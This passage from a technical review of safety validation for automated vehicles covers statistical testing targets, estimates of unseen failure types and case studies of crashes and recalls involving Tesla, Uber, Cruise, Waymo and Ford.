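The list is useful as a checklist, but the numbers are weak evidence. Companies describe causes in different amounts of detail, and Fu and colleagues counted a fault only when a report clearly stated one, so vaguely described faults may have ended up in another category. A company with cautious test drivers will report more disengagements than one whose drivers wait, even if their software is equally good. In the videos, an object missing from the display may still have been on the software's internal list. The 87% also includes cases that would have been dangerous only if other road users had behaved differently, and it is a share of scenarios with errors, not of all driving.

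The reports are even less useful for finding triggering conditions. Fu and colleagues classified outputs rather than root causes because tracing root causes requires detailed information about a car's hardware and software. An entry such as "missed object" gives an analyst no reason to suspect low sun as the trigger.

### Measuring what the logs cover

A team can look for gaps in what its fleet has recorded instead of waiting for failures. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, August 2026), a paper from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, proposes a scheme for this. It lists 21 behaviours: eight for highways, eight for cities and five for freight hubs. Software would label each piece of a log with the behaviour it contains and the ODD conditions at the time. With four kinds of weather and three of light, for example, the 21 behaviours form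 252 combinations, and the team could send cars to record any missing from the logs.

Shinde and colleagues leave the coverage score to future work and report no results on real logs. Their scheme can also count a failure to detect an object as coverage of ordinary driving. If the car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle in low sun, software that labels what the car did will record lane keeping in low sun, although the situation called for emergency braking. To avoid this, the team would have to label what the car should have done, which requires knowing that the vehicle was there.

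### Selection bias and closed data

Upload triggers catch some errors more often than others, so the clips they save give biased statistics. Suppose a network misses 100 vehicles by day and 100 at night, and drivers notice 80 of the daytime misses but only 20 of those at night. The uploaded clips would make it look as if the network misses four times as many vehicles by day. To correct for this, the team has to record which trigger saved each clip and use random uploads to estimate how often that trigger fails to fire. Those estimates also help the team judge how many triggering conditions remain unknown.

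Outsiders can rarely check such work because the large collections belong to individual companies. The Argoverse 2 recordings used in the search contests total about 4.2 hours, while Waymo's case study covered more than six million miles. Davidson and colleagues consider their method too slow for real applications, so good results on 1,000 recordings do not show that it is ready for fleet data.

Companies share some rare scenes. Waymo has published 4,021 segments, and NVIDIA's *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026) uses a test set of unusual scenes from a large driving collection. But Waymo's release contains camera images and the car's movements, but not the output of Waymo's perception software, so other developers cannot tell which scenes that software misread.

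There is little public evidence that companies routinely exchange triggering conditions. Legal caution is one likely reason. Even the paper by Shinde and colleagues, which describes no failures, repeatedly states that it sets no standard of care. Companies would also need to share more than a phrase such as "stopped vehicle in low sun", because another carmaker would need the speed, the sensors and the number of missed frames to judge whether its own car might fail in the same way.

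## Estimating the risk from scenarios nobody has found

A team still has to judge the risk from triggering conditions it has missed, however many it finds in workshops, simulations and fleet recordings. ISO places the missed conditions in Area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios. Nobody can measure this area directly, because a scenario is no longer unknown once someone finds it.

"Reducing" the area can therefore mean making the car safer, for example by discovering that it misses stopped vehicles in low sun and correcting the fault. It can also mean learning more about how often the car fails. If a team drives another million kilometres without incident, the car is as dangerous as before, but the team can rule out some failure rates that it could not rule out earlier. Statistics help with this second kind of reduction, because they can put an upper limit on how often a car fails even when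 nobody has identified the scenarios in which it does.

### From an acceptance criterion to a validation target

Engineers convert an acceptance criterion, such as a limit on rear-end collisions per kilometre, into a testable validation target, such as the distance a car must cover without braking needlessly.

Suppose human drivers in some country have one rear-end collision every 2 million kilometres. A cautious team treats every needless braking as a collision, so it allows one needless braking per 2 million kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues describe how ISO relaxes this limit by dividing the tolerable rate of harm by the probability that needless braking leads to harm. If another vehicle follows closely in 20% of cases and its driver reacts too late in a quarter of those, one needless braking in 20 causes a collision. The tolerable rate rises to one per 100,000 kilometres, and testing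 it takes a twentieth of the driving.

In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze and colleagues find three faults in ISO's version of this calculation. It leaves out some of the conditions each probability depends on, and it assumes that only one hazardous behaviour can cause the harm. It also treats probabilities from field data as the same for every car. A system that works only in traffic jams has a vehicle close behind it far more than 20% of the time, so its developers could not use the 20% figure from general traffic.

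### Driving without a failure

If failures occur independently at a constant rate *r*, the probability of driving a distance *d* without one is e^(−rd). Setting this probability to 5% gives the distance needed for 95% confidence:

d = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

To show a rate below one failure per 100 million miles, a team needs about 300 million failure-free miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take almost 14 years to drive that far. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, by engineers from BMW, two consultancies and the Technical University of Munich, calls this the "approval trap".

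The 95% means that a car exactly at the permitted failure rate would pass only 5% of the time. Safer cars often fail the test too. A car with half the permitted rate would pass 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it would pass 74% of the time. After a failure, the team cannot keep driving until the measured rate is low enough, because that gives a car above the limit another chance to pass by luck. The team can decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but then it has to drive about 474 million miles.

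The target distance also depends on the confidence level and, in a Bayesian calculation, on the starting belief about the failure rate, which the calculation then updates. ISO prescribes no confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, its example uses 67%, which requires a distance of 1.1/r, while 99% would require 4.6/r. In a Bayesian calculation, a starting belief spread evenly over all rates again gives 3/r. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on rates near zero, gives 1.9/r. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the even spread unless someone can justify another, which is sensible because Jeffreys' prior would shorten the distance in the example by about 108 million miles without any new evidence about the car.

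All these figures are valid only if the test driving resembles customers' driving. Three hundred million miles in a desert state provide little evidence about performance in snow. The failure rate must stay constant, which it does not if glare is common in winter and rare in summer, and the software must stay the same. Testers must also notice every failure. If they notice only half, 300 million apparently failure-free miles support an upper limit of one failure per 50 million miles.

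### Adding up the conditions

A team can avoid much of this driving by estimating the risk separately for each condition:

total failure rate = sum over conditions of (how often the condition occurs × failure rate in it)

Suppose the conditions in the table cover all of a car's encounters with stopped vehicles.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Failures per million encounters in this condition | Contribution to the total, per million |
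|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 80% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Night | 15% | 5 | 0.75 |
| Rain | 4.5% | 20 | 0.9 |
| Low sun | 0.5% | 2,000 | 10 |

The total is about 12 failures per million encounters, and low sun causes 80% of them. To show that low sun contributes at most 10 failures per million encounters, the team has to show a failure rate below 0.2% in low sun. This takes about 1,500 failure-free approaches in low sun. Testers can collect these by seeking out the right roads at the right time of day, while ordinary driving would take 300,000 encounters to produce as many.

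The result depends on accurate exposure figures. If many customers commute west and low sun makes up 1% of their encounters, the same 1,500 approaches support a limit of only 20 failures per million encounters. The method also reduces testing only for conditions that testers can seek out or stage. Showing that clear daylight contributes at most one failure per million still takes 2.4 million encounters. Because each of the four limits can be wrong, the team needs 98.75% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in the total, which raises the multiple from 3 to 4.4.

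Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, build such a sum from field data. They divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and record a component's successes and failures separately for each. A situation with few observations gets a high uncertainty value, so engineers can see where evidence is missing, which a single overall rate would hide. The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within a situation. If "clear daylight" includes the minutes before sunset, that assumption fails and the average again hides the failures caused by glare.

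Putze and colleagues extend the sum to the whole causal chain. They multiply the probability of each triggering condition by the probabilities of hazardous behaviour, of a hazardous event and of harm, then add the products for all combinations. The total is an upper limit on the probability of harm if harm arises only from identified combinations, so it excludes area 3. A team can reserve part of the permitted risk for area 3, as Salay and colleagues do in their template, but it cannot work out from the sum how much to reserve.

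### Dividing the evidence among sensors

Another way out of the approval trap is to test the parts of a redundant system separately. In *Assessing the Safety of Environment Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2020) derive reliability requirements for individual sensors and check them with a combination of field tests, proving-ground tests and simulations. They conclude that this could make the test effort feasible.

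An example in the BMW framework shows how estimating each sensor's miss rate separately reduces the number of test encounters needed. A car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. With a uniform prior, their estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the car as a whole would take roughly 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters.

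Almost all of that gain depends on the sensors' errors being independent. If one encounter in 10,000 happens in rain heavy enough to make two of the sensors fail, the true failure probability is ten times the estimate. A sample of 1,000 encounters has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. Betschinske and colleagues report that Berk and co-workers also use a model that allows for dependent errors, but a team still needs data to estimate the dependence.

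The three approaches cover different parts of the problem. Putze and colleagues set out how to combine the probabilities but leave open how to obtain them. Berk and colleagues address how to obtain them for perception. BMW and its partners extend the analysis to the vehicle. They measure the uncertainties in the system and its surroundings, run them through many simulated hazard scenarios to estimate the remaining risk, and check which uncertainties affect the result most. Their framework is the only one of the three used for a product, a Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams that BMW developed and had approved with its help. The published numbers are illustrative, so outsiders cannot check the risk estimate for that car. All three approaches start from scenarios or conditions that someone has listed.

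### A threshold moved to another condition

Summing over conditions requires evidence from each one. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung test whether teams can assume that a good result in one condition will hold in another.

The lidar detector consists of four separately trained networks. It computes two measures of uncertainty for each detected car: how much the networks' predicted boxes differ, and how low their confidence scores are for a car being there. The software rejects detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The performance target limits the share of accepted detections in a frame that are wrong, averaged over frames.

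Patel and Jung first select a threshold in one condition. They test candidates in order, starting with the strictest, until one does not demonstrably meet the limit, and keep the candidate before it. If the data are independent, the chance that the selected threshold fails to meet the limit is at most 5%. They then apply this threshold unchanged to recordings from another condition and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there.

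- If the whole interval is within the limit, the target is **applicable** in the new condition.
- If the whole interval is above the limit, the target is **not applicable**.
- If the interval includes values on both sides, the result is **not determined**.

They moved thresholds in both directions between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between the public data sets KITTI and nuScenes, each of which had its own trained detector. When frames were treated as independent, 168 of the 240 results were conclusive. At a limit of 1%, only the transfer from nuScenes to KITTI with the disagreement measure failed in all five random divisions of the data. At a looser limit of 10%, thresholds moved to far objects or into rain also failed in at least four of the five divisions for at least one measure.

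A threshold could meet the 1% limit and still be almost useless. The transferred thresholds that met it accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, so they kept wrong boxes from the planner largely by rejecting detections of real cars as well. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target that limits missed objects.

The team would not have spotted the problem from the area under the ROC curve either, a common quality score that measures how well uncertainty separates wrong detections from correct ones. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The score was 0.84 in clear weather and 0.86 in rain, yet with one transferred threshold the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17%. Wrong detections were more common in the rain recordings and spread differently over the frames, but neither difference affects the score. The rain recordings also came from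 different places than the clear-weather ones, so rain may not be the cause.

When Patel and Jung counted recorded sequences instead of frames, only five of the 240 results were decided, all of them applicable and all at the 10% limit. If the detector mistakes a bush for a car, it may do so in all 40 or so labelled frames of a nuScenes sequence, which amounts to one mistake rather than 40. The minimum number of independent units follows from the same reasoning as the failure-free distance:

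n ≥ ln(error probability) / ln(1 − limit)

For a limit of 1%, this requires 299 sequences to select a threshold and another 368 to test it, with no wrong detection accepted in any of them. The nuScenes validation set has 150 sequences, of which 24 show rain in daylight.

Counting sequences is safer, although it discards real variation between frames. The frame results are a good reason to distrust transferred thresholds, but they have no guaranteed error probability. The formula may be the most useful result for a safety team, because the team can use it to calculate how many drives into a low sun to plan before recording starts.

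### The chance of a new type of failure

None of this indicates how much is missing from the list of conditions. An estimate of that comes from work by the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, which *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces to their attempts to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. For failures of a car, it is:

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of failures recorded

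Suppose a team has recorded 400 failures, and 12 of them are each the only example of their type. The estimated probability that the next failure will be of a new type is 12/400, or 3%. If the team removed each failure in turn and looked for its type among the other 399, it would find no match 12 times out of 400.

The 3% is a share of failures rather than of driving, so if the cars record one failure every 10,000 kilometres, the team should expect a new type about every 330,000 kilometres. The estimate is also rough, since a standard 95% upper limit that holds for any mix of failure types is about 28% for these data.

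The calculation assumes that failures are independent draws from a mix that does not change. Thirty clips from one rainstorm are not independent, and they make a single type look thoroughly explored. Fixing a common failure changes the mix. The result also depends on how engineers define a type. If they merge the 12 single cases into broader groups that already have other members, the estimate drops to zero even though the car has not changed. The estimate also does not cover silent misses if the fleet's upload triggers never save them.

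*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from conditions that never appear in the data to those that appear too rarely to support a reliability claim. This correction is useful to a safety team because two recordings of a flooded underpass make it a known condition but provide hardly any evidence about how the car handles it.

Teams also tend to recalculate such an estimate as data arrive and stop testing when it looks good, which makes ordinary confidence limits invalid. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a limit that stays valid whenever the team stops. It treats testing as a bet that the chance of a new failure type per test is below some value *u*. In the simplest version, the bettor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + *u* after each test without a new type and by *u* after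 each test with one. If the chance is still *u* or more, the capital does not grow on average, so it has at most a 5% probability of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below *u*.

For *u* = 3%, this takes 102 tests if no new type appears, almost the same as under the 3/r rule. Each new type adds about 119 tests. Li and colleagues used a more refined mixture of bets and tried it on recorded sessions of AI coding agents. Because new types kept appearing, they needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that fewer than 10% of sessions would bring a new type of failure, compared with 30 under the 3/r rule. The method requires that the tests resemble actual use, or at least that the difference between the two is known.

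### When rare events dominate

Suppose 1,000 unknown conditions each cause one crash per 100 million kilometres, or one crash every 100,000 kilometres in total. In 10 million kilometres of testing, a team would encounter about 95 of these conditions, and fixing all 95 perfectly would lower the crash rate by less than 10%. Critics conclude that searching for triggering conditions cannot do much to reduce a risk made up of so many rare events.

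The estimates would at least reveal the problem. The test would produce about 100 crashes, so the total rate would be obvious. About 90 of those crashes would each be the only one of their type, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next crash is of a new type would be about 90%. The team would know that fixing individual conditions was not enough and that it needed a general measure, such as another sensor or a lower speed.

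The reply fails if an event is both very rare and very severe. A condition that occurs once in a billion kilometres has a 1% chance of appearing in the same test. Li and colleagues concede that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if the harm from a single failure has no limit. Car designers can limit the harm from a failure without knowing its cause. BMW's traffic-jam system works only up to 60 km/h, where a car has about a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 130 km/h, but this restriction means that drivers can use the system less often.

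Analysts can also use near misses to estimate how often rare crashes happen. Extreme value analysis fits a curve to the most critical moments in ordinary driving, such as the shortest times to collision, and extends it to actual collisions. Betschinske and colleagues report that its estimates have matched traffic statistics using much less driving than a failure-free test needs, but that the result depends heavily on how analysts measure criticality. The method also assumes that crashes are the far end of the same distribution as near misses. A detector that works perfectly until glare blinds it may produce few near misses to extrapolate from. Importance sampling in simulation avoids the wait for rare events, but the simulation model must already include them.

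### Evidence after a software update

A team will have changed its software many times by the time it completes 300 million miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. According to *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), a change to most modules in principle means repeating the validation of the whole vehicle. The paper proposes building the argument from separate analyses of components and the ODD, which engineers can reuse. This works best when only one module changes and its interface is stable. A retrained detector may have the same average miss rate but longer gaps between detections, and then the evidence about the tracker and planner no longer applies.

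Developers can also replay stored sensor recordings through the new software, which Betschinske and colleagues describe as common practice. This can replace a new test drive if the replay is validated and only software has changed. A new camera or camera position makes the old recordings less representative, and Betschinske and colleagues found no published method for judging how far such data still apply.

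Statistical methods can give partial weight to old evidence. In conservative Bayesian inference, a team states a few beliefs it can defend, then calculates with the least favourable assumptions that fit them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends this method to cars with rare failures, new software versions and new environments. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works through the example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The team is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter and, for each season, 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000.

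After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the team can be 84.4% confident that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this confidence to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter scenarios add less and less, because the car might still fail more often in summer than in winter.

The example keeps the software fixed, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. The belief that the new situation is no worse is harder to defend after retraining, which can improve detection in glare but worsen it in fog. The claimed failure rate is also far higher than a manufacturer could accept for crashes. Old mileage can therefore shorten the testing of a new version, but the team still needs to test that version in the conditions the update may have affected.

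Manufacturers can also limit how much a new version drives while evidence is scarce. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes earlier work on staged deployment, in which each period of safe operation justifies more driving in the next. By the 3/r rule, 30 million failure-free miles support an upper bound on the failure rate of one per 10 million miles. If the fleet drives one million miles in the following month, the expected number of failures should then be at most 0.1, even though the evidence is far too weak to justify a release to every customer.

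## Triggering conditions in documented crashes and recalls

Crash investigators start from the harm and work back to the condition that led to it. Their findings can test methods for listing triggering conditions, because analysts can compare what went wrong with what they could have listed beforehand. In the United States, NHTSA investigates defects and can demand recalls, which for driving software usually means an update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines probable causes and recommends changes but cannot enforce them. Manufacturers seldom publish their requirements, so deciding whether an insufficiency was in the specification or the performance usually takes some inference.

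### A trailer across the road

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S drove under a trailer that was turning left across the highway, and the car's driver died. Tesla's level 2 system, Autopilot, was in control at 74 mph (119 km/h). The triggering condition was a high trailer crossing the car's path, with its white side against a brightly lit sky, according to Tesla. The perception system's output contained nothing that the car would brake for, so the car neither warned the driver nor slowed down.

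The car's failure to brake for the crossing trailer was mainly an insufficiency of specification. When NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017, it noted that carmakers had designed the emergency brakes of that period for rear-end collisions, so missing a crossing trailer violated no requirement. Tesla also allowed drivers to use Autopilot on a road with junctions, although it had designed the system for motorways. The NTSB blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation. The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on.

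Lorries turn across such highways every day, so any survey of locations would have included this condition. The condition had been recorded by March 2019, but that month another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver also died.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system, with a safety driver on board, struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking a bicycle across the road in the dark, at a point with no crossing, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. The NTSB's final report of 2019 reconstructs how the software classified her.

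| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

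Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was crossing. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response to avoid braking for false alarms. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before impact and hit her at about 39 mph (63 km/h).

Uber's system detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact, so a test that counted missed objects would have rated it well. She was about 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle. At 44 mph, the car needed about 28 metres to stop with the maximum braking Uber allowed, 7 m/s².

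The unstable object classifications were a performance insufficiency. The specification was also insufficient because, as the NTSB found, the design did not account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Identifying this triggering condition requires no special method. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency brake during automated driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor.

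### Two Cruise recalls

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus at about 10 mph (16 km/h). Cruise explained that the car had detected both halves of the bus and then stopped detecting the front half. It kept predicting the rear half's movement from the predicted movement of the front half, and braked too late when the bus slowed. Since the car had detected the rear half, the insufficiency was in the prediction, and was probably a performance insufficiency. Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles.

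Articulated buses are common in San Francisco and belong on any list of triggering conditions for that ODD. A workshop that added one condition at a time might still have missed this case, because the error required both an articulated vehicle and a hidden front half. A test plan covering all pairs of conditions would have included it.

The second case is harder to foresee. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). According to Cruise's recall filing for 950 vehicles, the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. A review by the engineering firm Exponent found that her legs were visible to a side camera, but the software did not classify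 or track them.

Perception lost a person it had previously detected, and the specification let the car move after a collision without establishing that nobody was underneath. Few analysts would have listed a pedestrian thrown from another car, but they did not need to, because an STPA of the command "pull over after a collision" would soon have led them to consider a person under the car.

### Objects the car detected and misjudged

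In May 2024, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix was pulling over in an alley when it hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph (13 km/h). The pole stood at street level behind yellow lines, not on a kerb, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo issues another recall after driverless taxi crash* (2024). Nobody was hurt, but Waymo recalled all 672 of its vehicles.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, Waymo describes the condition unusually exactly. The pole was within the road's boundaries and in the car's intended path, and the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. Self Drive News lists one further condition, that the car had nothing else nearby to react to.

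Perception had detected the pole but gave it a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. This was a performance insufficiency, and the map lacked the edge that would have guarded against it. The affected software dated back to March 2022, so the weakness may have gone unnoticed for two years, perhaps because other objects and kerbs usually kept cars away from poles. An analyst could easily have listed street-level poles as a possible triggering condition, but would have found it harder to guess that the software would treat hitting one as nearly harmless. Running the detector on a few recordings of poles could have shown this.

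Two 2026 recalls also concern how the car responds to what it detects. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars may slow down without stopping when they detect a lane too flooded to cross on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that may drive at speed into motorway construction zones, either because they prioritise avoiding other hazards or because they fail to recognise the zone.

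### School buses and a disputed fix

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was flashing its red lights with its stop arm out, then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. American drivers must stop for a bus showing these signals. NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report of the incident, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

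The car had detected the bus and yielded to it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo's cars are designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. While a car waited, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus and drove it on to clear the path. This feature had existed for some time but caused the problem only from the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.

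The wrong prediction was a performance insufficiency, but it mattered only because the specification let "do not obstruct" override "stay stopped". Waymo's remedy reverses that priority. Stopped school buses were a known condition, and Waymo had already designed a response to them, but it had no test that kept the bus stationary long enough for the new software's prediction to change.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, which gives roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. This rate is a poor measure of how the vehicles behave around stopped school buses, because very few of those miles include one.

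Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. By then, Austin school officials had pointed to at least three incidents after the update, according to The Washington Times (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend service around schools, and that Waymo had declined because it considered the fixes sufficient.

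On 12 January 2026, in clear daylight in Austin, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus. The triggering condition was the same as in the autumn, but the cause this time was a weakness in remote supervision, which fixing the recalled code could not have repaired.

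On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The incidents clearly did not stop, but the fact that most came after the fix is only limited evidence against it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas the period after the fix covers almost a year, and NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny (2026) notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate whether the incident rate fell.

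Waymo's chief safety officer says that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers and that none of the incidents involved a collision (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). The company also says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks why the company had not found or fixed the behaviour before the public noticed it. Waymo's chronology provides part of the answer. The company's field monitoring detected an event on 22 September, but its engineers identified the cause only in October, after rates had risen.

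### Stationary vehicles at motorway speed

Ford's BlueCruise is a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. On 24 February 2024, a Ford using it in San Antonio hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at night. On 3 March, another hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia. The two crashes killed three people. In both, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before impact, according to Collision Repair Mag.

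NHTSA, which has its own BlueCruise investigation, said in January 2025 that Ford had designed the system not to respond to reported stationary objects at or above 62 mph (100 km/h), to avoid needless braking. If so, even a correct detection would not have made these cars brake. This is an insufficiency of specification, and Ford knew about the condition because it chose the limit.

A supervising driver was supposed to compensate for the system's limitations. The NTSB found that the driver in Philadelphia was impaired by alcohol, probably distracted by a phone and driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. It also faulted Ford for letting the system run at that speed. CNN (2026) reported that driver monitoring was ineffective in both crashes because it did not detect glances away from the road. In ISO 21448 terms, the drivers' behaviour was indirect misuse, and the monitoring also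 had an insufficiency.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

The investigation closest to the low-sun example concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a level 2 system that uses only cameras. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four reported crashes. It now covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In one of the crashes, on 28 November 2023, a Tesla killed a pedestrian.

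The triggering condition is a road user ahead combined with glare, fog or airborne dust. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

#### Detecting a degraded camera

When Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise impaired cameras and warn the driver. This safeguard is reasonable because recognising a washed-out image is much easier than finding a vehicle in it. NHTSA is concerned that the safeguard also failed. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

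A late warning can be as useless as no warning. At 110 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 78 metres to stop, and it travels another 76 metres if the driver takes 2.5 seconds to react. The warning therefore has to come about five seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. Because the software cannot detect the obstacle, it must base the warning on visibility alone.

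This makes false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in 1% of driving minutes, and the software warns the driver in 90% of those minutes and 5% of the others. Only about 15% of its warnings are justified, and drivers will learn to ignore them. Raising the warning threshold reduces false alarms but delays or prevents some justified warnings.

NHTSA is now looking into how Tesla handled this trade-off. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. It also requests the thresholds, the numbers of correct and false warnings, and the number of training examples showing fog, glare and dust. A degradation detector is itself a learned perception component, so it needs its own list of triggering conditions and its own slices of test data.

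#### Specification or performance

Like every camera system, Tesla's cameras and network have a performance limit in glare. Documents that NHTSA has requested may show whether the specification was also insufficient. They include Tesla's maximum detection distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and a description of the conditions that the system cannot recognise. If Tesla had set no minimum detection distance for fog, the network could miss a vehicle in fog without violating the specification. If it had set one, the crashes would point to a performance insufficiency.

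#### Tesla's account

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, though not necessarily prevented them, and would have made no difference to the other six. When NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation in March 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or to which cars.

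Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the network uses less processed sensor data than an ordinary image. That could recover contrast lost in processing, but it cannot recover light that never reached the sensor or detail in a saturated pixel, and it would do little about fog or dust. NHTSA has requested the test results.

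Tesla's website states in small print that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA's letter cites this alongside other public statements. When someone posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". The company posted that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over when the view ahead turns white, even though the safety argument for a level 2 system depends most on the driver at that moment.

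#### Foreseeability and current state

Low sun and fog appear in every catalogue of camera problems, and NHTSA calls them relatively common. Tesla evidently foresaw them, since it built a degradation detector. NHTSA is also asking about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public and could be narrower than the title suggests.

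In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall request. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. In the documents published so far, NHTSA has raised concerns but has not found the cars defective. It is examining six more incidents and believes there may be others, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for crashes with FSD engaged.

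### What analysts could have listed

| Case | Triggering condition | Main insufficiency | Perception output | Could analysts have listed it? | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | Trailer crossing the highway | Specification | Nothing to brake for | Yes | Inattentive driver, truck failing to yield |
| Tempe | Pedestrian away from a crossing | Both | Detected, class kept changing | Yes | Distracted safety driver, delayed braking |
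| Cruise, bus | Articulated bus with its front hidden | Performance | Detected, motion mispredicted | Yes, as a pair of conditions | Late braking |
| Cruise, dragging | Person under the car | Both | Lost after impact | Hardly, except by analysing the command | Rule to pull over |
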